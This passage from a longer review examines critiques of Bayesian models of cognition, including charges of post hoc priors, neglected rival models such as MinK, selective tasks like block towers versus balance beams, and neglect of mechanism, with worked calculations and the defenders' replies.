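Bowers and Davis object to Norris's statement that consideration of the data had not influenced the model in any way, not to the revisions themselves. They are right, at least about the later versions. The frequency effect is a success for the Bayesian Reader, but the letter schemes came from ordinary theorising about how people read, so their success is little evidence about whether readers are optimal.

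### The card task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised one of the best-known demonstrations of poor reasoning. People see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A, its number is 2. Only the A and the 7 could reveal a violation, but people often choose the A and the 2.

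Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is close to optimal if people are trying to gather information rather than apply logic. In their model, people want to know whether A and 2 go together or are unrelated, and they turn over the cards they expect to be most informative. The 2 is a good choice if both A and 2 are rare.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this rarity assumption. It assumes that people start with even odds between two hypotheses: every A has a 2 on the other side, or letters and numbers are unrelated. The 7 stands for any number other than 2, and the K for any letter other than A. If one letter in ten is an A and one number in five is a 2, the chance of finding an A behind the 2 is 0.5 under the rule and 0.1 without it. The 7 is less useful because the chance of finding an A behind it is low in either case, at zero under the rule and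 0.1 without it. In bits, where one bit would settle the question, the expected information is 0.61 for the A, 0.15 for the 2, 0.05 for the 7 and 0.01 for the K, so people's preference for the A and the 2 is sensible.

Now suppose half the letters are A and 60 per cent of the numbers are 2. The 7 becomes the most informative card at 0.31 bits, followed by the A at 0.24 and the 2 at 0.09. The logical answer, to turn over the A and the 7, is now also the best way to gather information, although neither the rule nor the goal has changed.

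Bowers and Davis collect several objections to the assumption. Neither A nor 2 is rare among the four cards on the table. A review of 65 experiments on a related task, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if" statement, found that the same approach fits only if the two events are fairly common. Because every card carries some information, the model also does not explain why people choose only one or two.

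Oaksford and Chater replied that people read "if" differently in the two tasks. The rule is presented as a conjecture to test in the card task but as an assertion to accept in the inference task, and they think people assume rarity only in the first case. They attributed the number of cards people choose to similar features of the situation. They also argued that the failure on the inference task did not refute their theory, because the mental processes that carry out the reasoning may also affect the results.

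Bowers and Davis reply that such processes could equally alter the predictions the model gets right, so a theorist cannot use them to excuse the failures and still take full credit for the successes. This seems correct. The distinction between conjecture and assertion is plausible, and Griffiths and colleagues say the original model makes predictions that distinguish it from non-Bayesian explanations. The model also implies that people who believe A and 2 are common should choose the 7 more often, which an experiment could contradict. But the model cannot count as evidence that people are close to optimal while researchers set the rarity of the events separately for each task to fit the answers.

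### Penalty kicks

Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Kickers are most likely to score when they aim for the upper corners, but they usually shoot low. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued in 2009 that both behave optimally, because they care about more than whether a goal is scored. A goalkeeper feels worse about a goal after standing still than after jumping, and a kicker would rather have a shot saved than miss the net.

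An example with invented numbers shows how easily this explanation can fit. Suppose that a goalkeeper saves 30 per cent of penalties by waiting and 20 per cent by jumping. If conceding a goal causes 1 unit of displeasure after a jump and 1 + r units after waiting, the expected displeasure is 0.8 for jumping and 0.7 × (1 + r) for waiting. Jumping is therefore optimal if r is greater than about 0.14, and waiting is optimal if it is smaller. Until someone measures r, a modeller can choose a value that makes either decision rational.

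Bowers and Davis find the explanation reasonable but point out that the researchers could also have called the players optimal if the players had maximised saves and goals. As a claim about optimality, this is the clearest just-so story of the four cases, although researchers could improve it by measuring how players feel about different outcomes and using that to predict their choices. It also has the least to do with Bayesian inference, because all the flexibility is in the utility function, and the same criticism would apply to any theory that explains choices by what people want.

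### Two answers to "why"

Defenders often say that Bayesian models can explain why people behave as they do. One such explanation, which Bowers and Davis call a Type 1 answer, is that the behaviour is close to the best solution to the problem people face. This explanation works only if the modeller derives the solution from the problem itself. Bowers and Davis argue that once the modeller has adjusted the prior to match the data, the model describes what people do but no longer explains it as optimal.

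A Type 2 answer starts from behaviour that looks irrational and seeks assumptions that would make it rational. For example, patients are more likely to accept a treatment with an 80 per cent survival rate than one with a 20 per cent death rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Craig McKenzie suggested that people draw information from the choice of words, because a doctor who mentions survival is often hinting that the treatment is a good option. They keep this expectation in the laboratory, where it no longer applies. On this account, their choices are rational given what they assume about speakers.

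Bowers and Davis object to Type 2 answers for two reasons. First, several different sets of assumptions may fit the same behaviour, and modellers rarely compare them. Second, such answers are not distinctively Bayesian. Evolutionary psychologists give similar ones, for example when they propose that people who grew up together are seldom attracted to each other because the mind treats shared childhood as a sign of kinship. Critics have long called some of evolutionary psychology's explanations just-so stories.

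Griffiths and colleagues reply that only Type 2 answers make sense, because what is optimal always depends on what people assume. The card task shows that they are right, since whether turning over the 2 is optimal depends on how common people assume A and 2 to be. But their answer makes it more important where the assumptions come from. If a model consists only of claims about the problem, changing the prior changes the theory, and the new theory needs its own evidence.

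In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis argue that modellers do not treat the assumptions as the main claim. The Bayesian Reader's letter scheme and its method for deciding whether a string of letters is a word both changed, but Norris maintained in every version that readers are close to optimal. That looks like a Type 1 answer. Weiss and colleagues likewise put optimality in their paper's title and said little about the contrast function that improved the fit. The criticism is more justified for the Bayesian Reader than for the speed model, because the preference for slow motion was a central claim of the speed model from the start.

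### Models and frameworks

Griffiths and colleagues also defend the Bayesian approach as a whole. They distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions about a particular phenomenon, from a framework, which is a general perspective and a set of tools for building models. They say that a framework, unlike a model, cannot turn out to be false, and that the same is true of evolution by natural selection and the germ theory of disease. Researchers should instead judge a framework by whether it keeps producing successful new predictions or produces models that need constant patching.

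In speed perception, an earlier Bayesian model failed when Stocker and Simoncelli fitted it to their data. It did much worse than their own model, and for one observer it did little better than tossing a coin. The priors they recovered gave far more probability to high speeds than the earlier model's bell-shaped prior did. Their own model could also have failed, but with 18 free parameters it fitted the results almost as well as a set of separate curves with 144.

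Bowers and Davis accept that frameworks should be judged by their productivity, but they think that only comparisons with rival models can show how productive a framework is, and that Bayesian modellers seldom make such comparisons. The distinction between framework and model also makes it easy to credit each success to the framework and blame each failure on the particular model, so that no failure counts against the framework. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev (2026) still describe the general claim that cognition is Bayesian as hard to falsify. They recommend testing the narrower claim that people's mental processes explicitly use Bayes' rule.

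Another reply is that other kinds of model are just as flexible. The designer of a neural network chooses its architecture, learning procedure, starting weights and training examples, and the author of a rule-based model can choose any rules. Bowers and Davis agree, and say they never claimed otherwise. They stressed the flexibility of Bayesian models because supporters had advertised them as having fewer free parameters than their rivals. The critics are right on this narrower point, because a modeller who sets a parameter by choosing a prior has still chosen its value.

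Bowers and Davis add that Bayesian models are harder to refute because they tend to predict less. A theory of the problem people are solving usually doesn't predict the effects of brain damage or explain why a response takes 450 milliseconds. This fairly describes many Bayesian models, but not the ones they criticise most closely. The Bayesian Reader predicts differences in response times, and Stocker and Simoncelli's model predicts how consistently people answer.

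The defenders' remaining argument is that a Bayesian modeller has to state the prior, whereas a neural network's learning procedure may act like a prior without anyone saying so. This is a real advantage, and it helped the critics, who could quote Weiss and colleagues' admission about the slow prior and list the changes to the Bayesian Reader. Stating the prior makes a just-so story easier to detect, but only a measurement or a successful prediction elsewhere can show that a model is not one.

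### Two proposed repairs

One way to repair the approach is to stop claiming that people are optimal. Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, distinguish between using a Bayesian model as a standard of rationality and using it as a description. A descriptive modeller uses priors and likelihoods to state a psychological theory precisely, without claiming that the behaviour is rational. The modeller can then estimate a prior from people's answers and compare it with alternatives, as with any other statistical model. Tauber and colleagues think much of the confusion in the dispute comes from mixing the two uses.

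Stocker and Simoncelli's priors fit the descriptive approach well, as estimates of what each observer expects. They can still be refuted. Stocker and Simoncelli proposed using an observer's prior and noise to predict the same person's performance on a different motion task. Weiss and colleagues had suggested a similar test of whether the people who most underestimate the speed of low-contrast gratings also make the largest errors about the direction of overlapping ones. But fitting a prior does not explain why people have it. A researcher who claims that people expect slow motion because most motion is slow still has to measure the motion people encounter.

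In *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) trace the problem to the method of rational analysis. They use the philosophy of science and examples from the psychology of reasoning to explain what is wrong with the prevailing "pure" form of the approach, but conclude that researchers can still coherently pursue a modified version. The card task gives a reason to be suspicious of the method. Anderson's last step is to revise the analysis when its predictions fail, but this leaves open which part to revise. When the inference experiments did not fit the assumption that A and 2 are rare, Oaksford and Chater limited that assumption to the card task and kept the claim that people reason rationally.

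## The charge that rival explanations and awkward tasks are left out

A good fit proves little if a simpler model fits as well, or if researchers have tried the model only on tasks that suit it, even when they have measured the prior independently. Critics have raised both objections to an experiment on everyday predictions that Griffiths and the other defenders cite as an example of well-constrained assumptions.

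### Films, poems and pharaohs

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked two groups of undergraduates, 208 in one and 142 in the other, to make predictions from a single number. For example, students predicted a film's total takings given that it had taken $10 million so far, or the length of a poem given that a friend's favourite line was line 5. Each student made one prediction about each of five quantities. The study covered nine quantities in all, but the researchers excluded the length of marriages from their analysis because 52 per cent of students said that a marriage would last "forever".

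If t is the number in the question, the Bayesian answer comes from

P(total | t) ∝ P(total) × 1/total, for totals of at least t.

For most quantities, the prior came from public records, such as the box-office earnings of 5,302 films and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. The likelihood, 1/total, assumes that the question is equally likely to be asked at any point between zero and the total. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

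Priors of different shapes lead to different rules. Life spans follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years, so the best guess for a man of 18 or 39 is about 75, and for a man of 96 it is only a little above 96. Film takings follow a power law, with many small totals and a few enormous ones. If the prior is proportional to total^(−γ), the posterior probability that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ, and setting this to one half gives

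prediction = 2^(1/γ) × t.

For films the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $40 million so far should earn about $60 million in total. The reigns of pharaohs follow a third kind of curve, for which the best prediction adds a constant number of years to the length of the reign so far.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum found the students' median answers indistinguishable from the model's for life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. They had not adjusted any parameter to produce this match. The answers for cake baking times were also close, although those times follow no simple curve.

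The students overestimated the pharaohs' reigns. To find out why, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically ruled, and the median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true figure. For a pharaoh who has already ruled for 11 years, a prior based on that belief raises the predicted reign from 17.5 years to 23.4, and the model's predictions then matched the original answers. Because the belief was measured independently, this result supports the claim that students reason in a Bayesian way, but from an inaccurate prior. For time spent on hold on the telephone, nobody knew the true distribution, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted the prior to the answers, so that case cannot count as evidence of optimality.

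### Two remembered cases

Each student had answered only one question about each quantity. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out that the median of a crowd can be accurate even if nobody in it knows the distribution. Their rival model, MinK, assumes that each person remembers only a few cases. Suppose someone remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84 and is asked what age a 50-year-old man will reach. The person discards the 40 and answers 80, the smaller of the other two. If the man is older than every remembered case, the person adds a fixed percentage to his age. With just two memories per person, MinK matched the 2006 results more closely than the Bayesian model did.

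It could do this because choosing the smaller of two memories has much the same effect as the Bayesian likelihood, which also favours smaller totals. Suppose someone predicting the total for the film that has made $40 million remembers two films that made more. If film takings follow the power law that gives the 1.5 rule, the smaller of the two remembered totals has a median of about $65 million, close to the Bayesian prediction of $60 million. MinK also assumes that people's memories are random draws from the real distribution, so across many people the heuristic uses the same environmental statistics as the Bayesian model.

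Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two models. They asked 35 people in Australia and the United States to make 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. After the first question about a quantity, the computer picked each new starting number at random between zero and the person's previous answer.

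This is a chain like the ones in the fish experiments, but within one person, so if people draw their answers at random from the posterior, those answers should come to reflect the prior. MinK implies that people instead get stuck on one answer. Someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will sooner or later answer 70. No later question can then mention an age above 70, so the answer will be 70 every time. In simulations with two memories, at least 94 per cent of runs had become constant after ten trials for five of the six quantities analysed, and 77 per cent had for the sixth, film takings.

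Over the last ten trials, people's answers rose on average with the starting number for all six quantities, so people did not get stuck. The evidence is strongest for film takings, where all but one of the 35 people showed a rise. For running times, 16 people showed no rise, but this hardly counts against the Bayesian model, which also predicts nearly constant answers because most films are about the same length.

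The comparison of the overall distributions is less one-sided than it looks. Lewandowsky and colleagues report an average error of 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for MinK with two memories. But this average mixes errors in different units, including millions of dollars, lines of verse and minutes in the oven, and film takings account for most of the gap. The Bayesian model came closer for four of the individual quantities, and MinK came slightly closer for poems and life spans.

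The posterior median, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum had used as the model's prediction in 2006, would also have failed this test. If someone always multiplied a film's takings by 1.5, their answers would shrink towards zero, by about 45 per cent per trial over a long chain, because each new starting number is a random fraction of the last answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues assumed instead that people draw at random from the posterior, which is consistent with the 2006 results because the median of many such draws is the posterior median. They acknowledge that neither the prior nor the way people turn it into an answer can be observed on its own, so the experiment tests only the combination.

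### Whether the rivals were real rivals

Bowers and Davis say that when Bayesian modellers do test alternatives, these are often "straw man" theories, and they cite this experiment as an example. The criticism seems unfair here, because MinK was a published model that had matched the earlier data better, and the researchers tested it with the number of memories its authors preferred.

However, the result rules out less than it may seem to. It counts against models in which a person relies on the same few cases every time, whether they report the smallest, the average or one at random. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that the experiment could not distinguish the Bayesian model from one in which people have a large store of cases and retrieve a few new ones for each question, with a preference for smaller totals. People may therefore know many more than two cases without representing a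 probability distribution.

Griffiths and colleagues also question whether every comparison is appropriate. A Bayesian model and a model of the mechanism belong to different levels of explanation, so a better fit for one need not count against the other. They expect a correct account of the mechanism to fit better, since it can capture how real behaviour falls short of the ideal. They also say that comparisons are common in practice, and mention a study of visual search by Wei Ji Ma and others that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones.

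The point about levels is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the challenge that MinK poses to the Bayesian account of everyday predictions. The two models make different assumptions about what people know, and a person cannot both know the whole distribution of film takings and know only two films. If a defender treated every better-fitting heuristic as a description of the mechanism, a heuristic's better fit could never count as evidence against the Bayesian model.

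### Probability matching

The same disagreement arises over a simple guessing task. Suppose a light appears at random, on the left in 70 per cent of trials and on the right in the rest. A person who always guesses left will be correct 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70 per cent of trials, which psychologists call probability matching. Their expected accuracy is only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

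David Wozny, Ulrik Beierholm and Ladan Shams argued in 2010 that matching is close to optimal if people are looking for a predictable pattern. Bowers and Davis object that the three researchers never considered a simpler explanation, a network that adapts to feedback without behaving optimally. In win-stay, lose-shift, a very simple strategy of this kind, a person repeats a correct guess and switches after a wrong one. Because exactly one side is correct on each trial, the person always guesses whichever side was correct last time. If left is correct 70 per cent of the time, the person therefore guesses left 70 per cent of the time, without estimating any probability.

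Lewandowsky and colleagues explain matching by random draws from the posterior, as in their own experiment. This explanation weakens the claim that people are rational, because always guessing left has the highest expected value. To count matching as evidence of rational inference, a defender needs a further assumption, such as that a single draw takes less effort than working out the best answer. Results pooled over a group are even weaker evidence, because a group will also match if 70 people out of 100 always guess left and the other 30 always guess right.

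Trial-by-trial data can separate the explanations even when the overall proportions are identical. After a correct guess of left, a person who follows win-stay, lose-shift always guesses left again, while an experienced person who draws from the posterior guesses left 70 per cent of the time, whatever happened on the last trial. But Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) showed that a relative of win-stay, lose-shift, "Win-Stay, Lose-Sample", can approximate Bayesian inference, so evidence that people keep a guess until it fails would not refute every Bayesian account.

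### Towers and balance beams

A rival model may also be hard to beat on one task and easy to beat on another, so the choice of task matters. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, argue that the Bayesian literature may report a disproportionate number of successes. (Ernest Davis is a computer scientist, not the Colin Davis who wrote with Bowers.)

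Their main example is a study by Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum, who showed people computer images of block towers and asked whether each would fall and in which direction. In the study's model, people apply Newton's laws correctly but see each block's position with some random error. The model predicted people's answers closely, and the researchers concluded that intuitive physical judgments can be seen as probabilistic inference over the principles of Newtonian mechanics.

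Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which depends on the same physics. Suppose three equal weights hang two units to the left of the pivot and two hang four units to the right. The turning forces are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the beam tips to the right. Many untutored adults, like children, consider only the number of weights and say left. A small perceptual error cannot explain this mistake, because a person would have to see a distance of four units as less than three. Marcus and Davis found that the model implies people will always answer correctly, for a wide range of beams and any reasonable amount of noise.

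People also do badly at predicting the path of a rock released from a whirling string. It flies off in a straight line, but most people in one experiment expected a curve. Marcus and Davis list similar contrasts in other areas. For example, people extrapolate well in the everyday prediction task, but irrelevant numbers can pull their estimates far off.

None of this refutes the tower model. People may judge a tower by imagining what will happen to it and a beam by applying a half-remembered rule. Another possible explanation is that the people judging the towers were MIT undergraduates, who may know more physics than most people. But both explanations limit the general claim about intuitive physics, and a theory that covers towers but not beams should predict which other tasks it covers. Marcus and Davis's list is also selective, because they chose failures to set against the successes. It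 shows that both exist, but not how common either is.

### Favourite lines and opening weekends

Marcus and Davis also reanalysed the everyday predictions. The original graph for poems showed people's predictions of total length. Such a graph makes even poor predictions look fairly good, because anyone given a poem's twelfth line knows it has at least twelve lines. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the predicted number of remaining lines, people's answers no longer looked indistinguishable from the model's.

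They had a more serious objection to the assumption that a friend's favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. In an online collection of favourite passages, most came from the beginning or the end, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. If people chose only first or last lines, a favourite twelfth line would have to be the last, and the right prediction for the poem's length would be twelve lines.

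Films raise the same problem because they earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days. A film now showing has therefore probably already earned most of its total, and predicting another 50 per cent is too optimistic. In Bayes' rule, these problems concern the likelihood, the chance of meeting a given line or running total, although Marcus and Davis describe them as problems with the prior.

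Griffiths and Tenenbaum stated this assumption openly and used it for every quantity, so they did not tailor it to each result. The model's success with several differently shaped priors is therefore hard to dismiss as luck. But if the assumption is wrong for real poems and films, people whose predictions match the model's are not making the best predictions about them. The results fit better with the more modest claim that people know roughly how such quantities are distributed and make a simple assumption about how they came across the example.

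### From beliefs to answers

To predict what a person will say or do, a modeller needs a response rule as well as a posterior. Marcus and Davis show how much the choice of rule can matter, using a 2012 study of communication by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. Participants saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Those acting as listeners bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue".

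Frank and Goodman's model assumes that speakers choose a word with probability proportional to how specific it is. "Circle" fits one object and scores 1, while "blue" fits two and scores 1/2. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. After allowing for how likely people thought a speaker was to mention each object, the model divides a $100 bet into $57 on the blue circle and $43 on the blue square. People's actual bets were close to this.

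Marcus and Davis kept the rest of the model and changed only the response rules:

| How speakers choose a word | How listeners bet | Bet on the blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to probability | $57 |
| Always the most specific word | Everything on the most probable object | $0 |
| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the most probable object | $100 |

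If speakers always use the most specific word, anyone who means the circle will say "circle", so "blue" must mean the blue square. Marcus and Davis point out that decision theory normally recommends choosing the best option every time. The rule that fits people's bets does not do this, so it is not optimal.

The wording of the task complicates this argument. Frank and Goodman told participants acting as speakers to divide $100 between the words according to how likely they would be to use each one. On average, they put 67 per cent on "circle". Marcus and Davis suspect that everyone would have said "circle" if simply asked which word they would use. They did not test this, but they are right that the instructions discouraged all-or-nothing answers. People who followed the instructions were reporting probabilities, so their bets are poor evidence about how speakers choose words in conversation.

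### The reply and the rejoinder

Six modellers, including Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Battaglia, answered in Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*. They pointed out that work on their theory of communication had used the same kind of response rule throughout. This rule, called softmax, gives each option a probability proportional to

exp(α × usefulness),

where α controls how strongly people favour the best option. If a word's usefulness is the logarithm of its specificity, α = 1 gives the two-thirds preference for "circle". Raising α to 5 makes the preference 97 per cent, which is almost the same as always choosing the best word. The rule is therefore a real constraint if α stays the same from study to study, but a flexible one if researchers fit α afresh each time.

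Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, conceded that the rule had been consistent in this area and credited the modellers for this, but replied that the problem remained elsewhere. The tower study assumes that people always choose the most probable answer, a study of infants assumes probability matching, and the everyday prediction study uses the median. One model of how people predict the path of a bouncing ball always chooses the most probable outcome, while another, for a very similar task, uses two softmax rules with four fitted parameters.

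This variety isn't always arbitrary. The median is a sensible answer when the aim is to keep the average error small, and the most probable option is best when only an exact answer counts. But to use that defence, a modeller has to say what people are trying to achieve before seeing which rule fits.

Goodman and colleagues also said that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that a Bayesian solution is optimal only relative to its assumptions. Marcus and Davis thought this sidestepped the problem, since every study could then use its own standard of optimality. Their example was the study of infants and squeaky toys, in which the researchers assumed that infants choose between four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 hypotheses that they considered about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 possible Bayesian models that would have been as well justified.

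That number alone does not show that the original conclusion was wrong. The choice of model would hardly matter if nearly all 7,500 predicted the same behaviour, but if they disagreed, the success of one would be weak evidence for Bayesian inference in general. Reporting how many of the plausible models fit would be more informative than reporting one that fits or counting the possible models.

### What a fair comparison requires

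Researchers should name the rival models, tasks and response rules before collecting data. Michael Frank (2013), one of the six who signed the reply, had already noted that many researchers find claims of optimality unfalsifiable because modellers rarely specify the problem and the assumptions independently. Critics should also choose their alternatives in advance. Marcus and Davis chose their alternative rules for the word task after the results were known, so their analysis shows that the fit depends on the rule, but not which rule people use.

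Researchers should also test all the models on the same data, from individuals as well as groups. MinK and the Bayesian model predicted similar medians for a crowd but very different answers for one person over 20 trials. Where the quantities have different units, researchers should put the errors on a common scale before averaging them.

The comparison should also penalise flexibility, because fitting one result is weaker evidence for a model that could have fitted many. Suppose that 60 out of 100 coin tosses land heads. If a model allows any bias and the bias is set to 0.6 after the tosses, the model makes the results about 7.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. But if all biases from 0 to 1 are weighted equally beforehand, the average probability the model gives the results is slightly lower than the fair coin's, by a factor of about 1.1. Testing models on data not used to fit them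 serves a similar purpose.

Such a penalty works only if it covers every choice the modeller made. A response rule or prior picked from four candidates because it fits best is a free choice, even if it has no adjustable parameters. In intuitive physics, researchers could avoid such choices by testing the same people on towers and balance beams. They would estimate each person's perceptual noise from the tower task alone, then test whether the Newtonian model predicts that person's answers about the beams better than a rule that counts the weights.

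## The charge that mechanism is neglected

A Bayesian model often describes only a problem and its best solution, whereas a rule that counts the weights on a balance beam describes something people might do in their heads. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argue that such a Bayesian model explains little about the mind unless the modeller also considers mental representations and processes. This criticism would apply even if the modeller had measured the prior and the model had outperformed every rival, because people can reach the same answers through different mental processes.

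### Three uses of Bayes' rule

Jones and Love distinguish three ways psychologists use Bayes' rule. In what they call agnostic Bayes, researchers use the rule only to analyse data, without making any claim about how people think. Bayesian fundamentalism explains behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to psychological or neural processes. Bayesian enlightenment combines a rational analysis with claims about the representations and algorithms people use. Jones and Love criticise fundamentalism and recommend enlightenment.

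Jones and Love think Bayes' rule itself explains little. In the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, a head adds two points and a tail subtracts two. After seven heads and four tails the score is 6, which means odds of 64 to 1. They compare this process to counting votes. Bayesian models differ in which hypotheses can receive votes and how many each has at the start.

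They therefore want modellers to treat the hypotheses and the prior as claims about what people represent. Evidence from memory experiments or child development could then support or contradict those claims. If the hypotheses are only a convenient way to state the problem, such evidence can't test them, and the model has little psychological content.

Jones and Love complain that many Bayesian models restate existing theories of mechanism. One of their main examples is a 2007 model by Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum of how people form general expectations about categories. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles, each containing a single colour, will expect a new bag to be all blue after seeing one blue marble from it. Children may similarly learn that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. The paper reported no new data, and an earlier neural network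 had already modelled similar learning.

### Behaviourism and evolutionary psychology

Jones and Love compare Bayesian fundamentalism with two other movements in psychology, one of which is behaviourism. Behaviourists explained what animals and people do by their surroundings and history of reward, and avoided theories about the processes in between. Bayesian fundamentalists also explain behaviour directly from the environment. The comparison is imperfect because Bayesian models contain many hypotheses and expectations, which a strict behaviourist would have rejected. It works only if these belong to the modeller's description of the problem rather than to the person's mind, and Jones and Love complain that modellers often leave this unclear.

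Evolutionary psychologists explain behaviour by the function it served for our ancestors, whose surroundings nobody can now observe. Jones and Love see a similar weakness in Bayesian models, whose assumptions about the environment are seldom based on measurement. Evolution also works with existing structures. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors and leave through a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the receptors, so it has no blind spot. An analysis of the problem of seeing would not predict the human arrangement. Bowers and Davis likewise argue that many of the most important constraints on theories of the mind come from biology, evolution and how the mind processes information, and have nothing to do with what is optimal.

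### Whether anyone is a fundamentalist

In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that Jones and Love's arguments would be a necessary corrective if Bayesian fundamentalism existed, but that it does not. They said that Bayesian cognitive scientists care deeply about algorithms, representations and, ultimately, neural circuits.

Bowers and Davis were surprised by this denial. They quote John Anderson, who wrote in 1990 that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside". But Anderson spent much of his career building ACT-R, a detailed theory of the steps involved in thinking. Fundamentalism therefore seems to describe some papers better than it describes the people who wrote them.

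In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) noted that almost all the commentators on their article agreed that the Bayesian approach needs a grounding in mechanism. But some claimed that every Bayesian model already has one, while insisting that critics should judge the models only at the computational level, which in Marr's scheme describes the problem and its solution. Jones and Love called this contradictory, because evidence about mechanism should be able to refute a model that makes claims about mechanism.

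Some Bayesian researchers openly make claims about mechanism. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, Gopnik proposes that children have causal models of the world and that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which they learn them. But Griffiths and the other defenders deny that people compute the optimal solution. Both positions are coherent, but a modeler has to choose between them before anyone can tell what evidence would count against the model.

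Bowers and Davis sort theorists by what they claim about the mind. An extreme Bayesian thinks that rational analysis is enough to explain behaviour. Their other two categories are methodological and theoretical Bayesians. The two sets of labels overlap:

| Claim | Jones and Love | Bowers and Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule is a tool for analysing data | Agnostic | Not a target of their criticism |
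| Rational analysis is enough to explain behaviour | Fundamentalist | Extreme |
| The ideal solution is a benchmark, and the mind may work differently | No separate label | Methodological |
| The mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations | Enlightened, if the model specifies how | Theoretical |

Bowers and Davis make the theoretical claim definite by setting four conditions for a Bayesian algorithm. It has to store priors, compute likelihoods, multiply the two, and do this for at least some alternative hypotheses. A doctor meets all four by interpreting a positive cancer test as a comparison of prior times likelihood for cancer (0.005 × 0.995) and for no cancer (0.995 × 0.01). The doctor may reach the same decision without meeting any of these conditions by following the rule "repeat the test if the patient is under 50".

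The conditions rule out many systems that merely behave sensibly, but they leave open how literally to take words such as "store" and "multiply". This question matters because of the algorithms that Bayesian researchers have proposed.

Bowers and Davis also doubt that the methodological position is worth much. They see little to gain from working out the optimal solution in detail if the mind's algorithms are not Bayesian. They argue that any system that learns from experience will behave somewhat like the optimum, and that where it doesn't, people usually don't either. They would change their view if Bayesian analysis often revealed a counterintuitive solution or a new prediction that other theories had missed, but they say this is rare. The work on causal judgment is arguably one such case, because it explained why people's ratings vary when the older measures predict that they should not.

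### Abstract models as a starting point

In *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) agree with Jones and Love that theories should combine computation with mechanism. They object to contrasting fundamentalist with enlightened research because, in their experience, the second grows out of the first.

One of their cases concerns how a learner comes across examples. A doctor trying to work out the healthy range for a hormone has seen one healthy patient, whose level was 60. Roger Shepard's analysis assumes that the doctor happened to meet this patient and then found out that they were healthy, so every range that includes 60 fits equally well, whatever its width. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths considered a learner who assumes instead that examples are random draws from the healthy range. A level that falls in both ranges is then three times as probable if the healthy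 range is 10 units wide as if it is 30 units wide, so two such patients would favour the narrower range by nine to one.

The 2001 paper contained little data and did not examine how people come across examples in natural settings. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum later studied how people's learning changes when the experimenter selects the examples differently. Navarro and others then tested a family of sampling assumptions and found that people differ considerably in which one they make by default.

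Navarro and Perfors also used a limit on working memory to explain why people looking for a rule tend to test cases that fit their current guess. They found that this is the best strategy for a learner with limited memory, but only under certain assumptions about the possible rules. A simplified calculation shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose someone can keep only one rule in mind, gives it a probability of 0.3, and can ask whether any case obeys the true rule. Suppose also that the possible rules overlap only by chance.

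- If each rule covers 10 per cent of cases, a case that fits the guess obeys the true rule with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the answer provides 0.95 bits of information. A case that does not fit the guess provides only 0.37 bits.
- If each rule covers 60 per cent of cases, a case that fits provides 0.86 bits and one that does not fit provides 0.98.

Testing cases that fit the rule is therefore sensible only when rules are narrow. Neither the memory limit nor the abstract analysis can explain the strategy on its own.

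Navarro and Perfors also turn the charge around, arguing that a researcher who ignores the problem people are solving can go wrong just as easily as one who ignores mechanism. In 2008 Yasuaki Sakamoto, Jones and Love compared a mechanistic model of category learning with a "rational" one, using categories that changed over time. Navarro and Perfors point out that the "rational" model was badly suited to changing categories, so it was not rational for that task.

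These examples show that abstract models can lead to theories of mechanism. When no one has yet developed such a theory from a model, the examples are less useful for working out which parts of the model are claims about the mind.

### Remembered cases as samples from a prior

The most direct answer to Jones and Love is an algorithm that people could plausibly carry out. Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) proposed one in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*. Psychologists have used exemplar models since the 1970s to explain how people sort things into categories. These models assume that people store individual cases and respond to a new one by comparing it with those in memory.

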